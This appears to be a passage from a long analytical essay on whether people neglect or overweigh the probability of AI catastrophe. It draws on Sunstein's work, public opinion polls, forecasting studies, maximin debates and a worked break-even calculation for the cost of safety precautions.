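Because the three chances multiply, money should go first to the disaster with the lowest ratio of s to a, sometimes with surprising results. Say humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while doubling the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%.

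The participants did fairly well at sending money where it would achieve most, but they responded far too weakly to how likely each disaster was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model of the participants' choices, in which the weight on survival odds was 0.97, while the best possible allocations required 3.63. The weight on the effect of spending was much closer to the best value, at 2.39 compared with 2.98. People also spread the money too evenly, giving the likeliest disasters too little. In a second experiment, the researchers reworded the problem and, in one version, printed the factor by which full funding would multiply each survival chance, but neither change improved the allocations.

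These results fit Sunstein's remark that people can neglect probability without any strong emotion, since nothing in the task was vivid. They don't support the idea that people round risks down to zero. People who sort dangers into safe and unsafe should allocate nothing to some disasters, but on average these participants allocated too much to the less likely ones. The experiment was a poor test of rounding, though, because every disaster had at least a 1% chance of happening and averages can hide individuals who allocated nothing. Some of the error may come from the unfamiliar arithmetic. Elga and colleagues suspect that people use rules of thumb suited to problems in which benefits add up, and they say the study needs repeating with policymakers and with concrete rather than abstract disasters.

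### Frightening people on purpose

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a New Republic article written after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein says people ignore official warnings because they are optimistic about their own chances, remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, and don't want to think about horrible things. He adds that complacency can spread through a group. He presents probability neglect as part of the cure rather than a cause, since people who focus on the worst case are likely to try to avoid it, whatever the odds.

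The 2002 essay likewise advises governments to show alarming images and leave out the statistics when they want to raise concern about a real danger such as smoking or reckless driving. By this reasoning, the killing scene in *AI 2027* might be good public communication.

One objection is that this exploits the weakness Sunstein had diagnosed. He rejects the charge of manipulation, provided that the government is democratically accountable and the risks are "genuinely serious". He says that companies that want people to take risks use similar techniques, and that a government may counter them with the same methods. But he also calls it undesirable to stir up fear this way when the risk is minuscule.

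Both conditions are hard to meet for AI. People disagree about whether the risk is serious, so the remedy is open only to those who think they have already settled that question. And the people issuing the warnings are mostly researchers, campaigners and company executives, whom voters cannot remove. The remedy also has a lasting drawback. If fear makes people ignore the odds, they will keep ignoring them when the odds change, so a public frightened in this way may be no calmer if better evidence lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 0.1%.

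### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they are worried about AI catastrophe, so they presumably don't round the risk down to zero. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

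The evidence for complacency is how low people rank AI among their concerns. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The magazine's staff give much the same explanation as Wiggins, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives.

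The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) goes further, arguing that the warnings of September 2026 raised belief without changing behaviour. It sums up the public response as "Nothing happened." Its most striking evidence is a February protest in London that drew about 300 people, the largest on AI safety until then. Because the protest came before the September warnings, it cannot show how people reacted to them.

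People may say they are worried and do little for reasons other than probability neglect. Many may not firmly hold the belief they report. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. That is about twice the share The Argument found among voters seven months later. A mid-September 2026 poll covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the figure at 63%, but this included everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk. The polls differ in date, sample and wording, but gaps this large suggest that many respondents make up an answer on the spot and have no settled probability to neglect.

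Politics also shapes the answers. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so a theory about vivid outcomes and missing victims doesn't by itself predict that only liberals would become more worried. Sunstein's point about complacency spreading within groups may help explain the difference.

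Other people may believe in the danger but feel helpless. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that most Americans expect superhuman AI to arrive, although just under two-thirds would support an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. People also do not know whom to turn to. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate. Someone who sees no way to stop a disaster may sensibly focus on rent and healthcare.

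People also like what AI does for them. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those found it helpful. This rival explanation partly overlaps with Sunstein's, because he argues that people who feel warmly about a product, such as alcohol or herbal remedies, tend not to think about its risks. But people can also weigh the benefits and decide that they want them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI and want to slow its development, not stop it. That preference seems to reflect weighing the risks against the benefits more than ignoring the risks.

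The strongest objection to the complacency argument is that an individual can do little about AI risk. A driver who wears a seat belt gets the whole benefit, and a homeowner who buys insurance is covered whatever the neighbours do, but people can't protect themselves from AI catastrophe on their own. Giving up chatbots would inconvenience a worried person every day and leave the risk almost unchanged. So a person can use AI all day, skip the protest, and still take a 10% chance of extinction seriously. Voting is a better test of concern than shopping or marching, so the 6% in The Argument's poll is better evidence than any figure about chatbot use. Even so, voters may rank an issue low because neither party offers them a choice on it.

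### Fear and calm from the same bias

Bryan Cantrill described contagious fear of AI in September 2026, while SmarterArticles described a public that had not reacted during the same weeks. If probability neglect can account for both the fear and the lack of reaction, it may not explain either.

The theory avoids this problem only if it predicts in advance who will overreact and who will do nothing. Sunstein's work suggests that this depends on how strongly people feel. A researcher would have to measure that separately, for instance by asking people how much dread an outcome arouses before asking what they would pay to prevent it. Otherwise the researcher would be reasoning in a circle, inferring from people's inaction that they felt nothing and then using that lack of feeling to explain the inaction.

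An arsenic-style experiment on AI that included that measure could test both arguments by giving different groups odds of catastrophe of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If the panic argument is right, people who feel strong dread will offer to pay about as much for a safety programme at 0.1% as at 10%. If the complacency argument is right, people who feel little dread will mostly offer nothing at the lowest odds. As the odds rise, their offers should jump rather than climb steadily, forming a low cluster and a high cluster with few offers in between. A vivid description should move people from the low cluster to the high one without changing their estimate of the odds.

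The other explanations lead to different predictions. If belief is shallow, people's own estimates will shift when the researcher rewords the question or asks again a month later. If people feel helpless, their offers will rise when they hear good evidence that the programme would work. If people hold back because acting alone seems futile, those who refuse to donate will still vote for a tax everyone has to pay. The 86% who told Quinnipiac they wanted safety standards fit this last prediction best, although saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit them to anything.

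## Whether AI catastrophe has a probability to neglect

Psychologists can demonstrate probability neglect because they tell their participants the odds. Nobody can tell the public the odds of AI catastrophe, and estimates range from nearly zero to more than half. If none of these estimates is trustworthy, it is unclear what probability frightened people are neglecting or calm people are rounding down to zero.

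In a footnote to his 2002 account of probability neglect, Sunstein makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. People in that position, he writes, "might do well to focus on the worst case", though the rest of the essay criticises people for doing so. The exception may cover one of his main examples, the anthrax letters. He writes that institutions faced "an unknown probability of a major health problem" and concedes that this was perhaps a case of uncertainty rather than risk, but he still considers the response disproportionate.

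The exception matters because judging options only by their worst outcome can be a mistake in one setting and reasonable in another. The students who used this maximin rule to choose between drugs could look up the exact chance of each side effect, but people who judge AI the same way may have no such figure.

### When nobody knows the odds

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) returned to the exception and discussed AI directly. The term "Knightian uncertainty" comes from the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that people can measure some kinds of uncertainty and not others. Sunstein uses it for situations in which people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

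He describes a scale that runs from risk to pure uncertainty. Under risk, an analyst can say that the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Under bounded uncertainty, which lies between the two ends, the analyst knows that the chance is, say, between 1% and 10% but has no idea where in that range it falls. Under pure uncertainty, the analyst has no usable range. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically risk, while 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty.

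Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will produce "horrific harm" within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Frequentists, who derive probabilities from how often similar things have happened, have no similar events to count. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it on evidence, could name a figure, but Sunstein suggests they would have no basis for it. He also distrusts the habits people fall back on when they don't know, which John Maynard Keynes had mocked in the 1930s. One is to assume that the future will resemble the past, so that AI must be safe because earlier inventions did no horrific harm. Another is to copy what everyone else thinks.

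Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Someone who boards a plane, for example, evidently thinks a crash is unlikely. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that the dogs still face real uncertainty.

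Sunstein doesn't say outright that AI is a case of pure uncertainty, which he calls "pretty rare." He thinks regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. His four figures for AI are only illustrations, but the lowest is 10%. If these figures spanned the true range, the uncertainty would be bounded, and few people would need a special rule to decide to take precautions.

### Choosing by the worst case

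Sunstein tests the maximin rule on two options whose odds nobody knows. The first has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5. The second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin means choosing the first, because −5 is better than −6. Giving up five units of possible gain to avoid that last unit of loss makes little sense if the unit hardly matters, but much more sense if it is the difference between life and death. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

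He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when three conditions all hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something intolerable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precautions against climate change and genetically modified crops, adding that the threat must be realistic.

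Human extinction is intolerable, but AI doesn't fit the condition about gains. Sunstein's main objection to applying maximin here is that removing AI's worst cases would also forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In *Maximin* (2020), he had already called the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some circumstances, including Knightian uncertainty. He also warned that new technology may bring "miracles", huge benefits that, like the worst cases, have a low or unknown probability. If nobody knows how likely AI is to kill everyone, nobody may know how likely it is to cure most cancers either, and applying maximin means counting only the first possibility. A defender of the rule can answer that a delayed cure may still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent.

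Maximin can also bankrupt a society that follows it. Sunstein imagines one facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to remove even one, it may have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He also remarks that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which earlier writers thought good cases for maximin, now look "badly out of date" as examples, and AI could come to look the same way.

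Sunstein defends the maximin rule against the common complaint that it makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of disaster. The complaint holds only if people know the chance is slight, and under pure uncertainty they don't know how likely disaster is.

Sunstein ends up closer to the worriers than readers of his 2002 essay might expect. He thinks no simple rule covers the hardest cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He lists AI among his examples. He says such measures will help people sleep, and if they turn out to be excessive, "well, so be it". The remark about sleep is consistent with his earlier work, in which he counted even baseless fear as a real harm. But he doesn't offer a worked-out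 decision rule, and in his opening note he describes the final paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

### What a P(doom) estimate is worth

Sunstein says little about why estimates for AI in particular might lack a basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that argument in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they go through the ways a forecaster might justify a number. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to AI catastrophe has happened. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, which nobody has observed,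 by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and applying physics. There is no equivalent theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

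A forecaster's track record cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. On one standard scoring rule, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Someone who habitually rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

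Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI, refuse to restrict AI development, and adopt policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about an event they consider impossible to forecast. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a potentially superintelligent species. Anyone who accepts this view has judged some routes to catastrophe unlikely, even without assigning them a probability.

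In a direct reply, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson agrees that nobody can quantify the risk precisely but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without exact odds, and argues that when a technology carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, they should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. As evidence that the risk from AI is nontrivial, he cites the survey in which over half of AI researchers put it at 10% or higher.

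Tokson also thinks people can make a rough estimate by splitting the catastrophe into three stages and multiplying their probabilities. They can judge the chance of superintelligent AI from the growth of AI's abilities, the chance that it will pursue the wrong goals from existing systems that have done so, and the chance that it will wipe people out from what humans and invasive species have done to other animals. The method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it doesn't narrow the answer much. If each of the three chances could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. The method is also in tension with his case for maximin, a rule that ignores probabilities. He recommends maximin because the odds are so uncertain, so a better estimate would weaken the case for it.

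Others argue that policymakers can't avoid using rough probabilities. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, defends quantified cost-benefit analysis even for extinction. Unlike a person offered a strange bet, a government can't decline to have a policy on AI, because doing nothing is also a policy, and any policy is a bet that its benefits exceed its costs. Phillips-Robins adds that applying maximin also requires probabilities. Its defenders say that it applies only to realistic or nontrivial threats, and setting that threshold means deciding how probable a threat must be. The rule also offers little practical guidance, because most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so the worst case remains possible under all of them.

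This argument shows that every policy is a bet, but not that anyone knows the odds. Sunstein's Labradors also bet without knowing the odds. Phillips-Robins accepts that calculations can go wrong when they multiply an enormous loss by a tiny, uncertain probability, and wants agencies to support such figures with a persuasive argument in words.

The newest forecasts haven't removed these doubts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts conducted in May and June 2026. Their median probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Answers for 2050 from the four AI models in the forecasting project that Harford describes also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

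AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. If faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, as the experts' answers imply, estimates of its probability may also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they are too high, because people who already find AI frighteningly powerful are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting.

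Harford doubts that exchanging these numbers is a good way to start the conversation. He says some people make predictions as small talk, and others to get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't work out from a P(doom) of 10% whether to guard laboratories against engineered viruses or power stations against hackers.

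Harford is less critical of forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can check them. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters will build a track record on questions like that one, although skill at forecasting fairly common events doesn't prove they can forecast extremely rare ones.

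### How likely is likely enough

A government deciding on a precaution needs to know only whether the probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the cost. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when uncertainty is bounded. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they don't know where in that range the benefits fall.

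For AI, let p be the probability of catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution, and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The expected loss is pL, and the precaution prevents rpL of it. It is worth taking if that exceeds C, which means

p > C / (rL)

If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be about $4,000 trillion, using $12 million per person, roughly the value US agencies place on preventing one death. A precaution that removes 10% of the risk would avert an expected loss of $400 trillion multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. If the precaution costs $100 billion, it is worth its cost when that probability is above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

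If the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of only $4 billion and isn't worth its price. At 1% it prevents an expected loss of $4 trillion, and at 30%, $120 trillion, so it is well worth its price in both cases. Someone deciding only whether to take the precaution can therefore treat 1% and 30% alike without error.

The most it makes sense to spend on a precaution rises in proportion to the probability of the harm it would prevent. Sunstein's arsenic experiment asked students for the most they would pay, so similar answers at different probabilities suggest that they gave probability too little weight. The Quinnipiac poll instead asked whether AI companies should have to meet safety standards, and a person could sensibly say yes whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 30%.

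People who disagree about AI can still all put the risk above a threshold this low. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, but both are above 0.025%. On these assumptions, both groups should support the precaution if it works over the same period.

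Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.025% |
| Extinction costs $600 trillion | 0.17% |
| The precaution removes 1% of the risk, not 10% | 0.25% |
| Delay also costs a million American lives | 3% |
| Forgone benefits bring the total cost to $100 trillion | 25% |

The $600 trillion, which Phillips-Robins quotes, is the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of the cost of extinction. With that figure, the sceptics' 0.12% no longer justifies the precaution. The original $4,000 trillion leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations, and it doesn't discount deaths decades from now. It also takes a value that agencies use for small individual risks and applies it to the death of a whole population. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its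 Costs*, proposes a way to improve such figures. The US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

A larger loss lowers the threshold, which explains Price's rule that worse disasters must be less probable before anyone can ignore them. But if L includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any precaution passes the test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

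Forgone benefits raise the threshold. If a pause in AI development delayed treatments that would have saved a million Americans, those deaths alone would add $12 trillion to the cost and raise the threshold to about 3%. A pause would then be justified if the probability of catastrophe were 30% but not if it were 1%, so ignoring the difference would be a serious mistake. A government can therefore justify cheap safety measures with a very rough estimate of the probability, but it needs a much better estimate to justify a long ban.

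Judging a policy also requires an estimate of r, how much the policy would reduce the risk, which may be even harder to estimate than p, the probability of catastrophe. Estimating r means comparing the world with the policy to the world without it. According to Alexander, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions of this type than on ordinary ones when researchers tested them about a year earlier. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make catastrophe more likely, r is negative for those restrictions, and no value of p would justify them on safety grounds.
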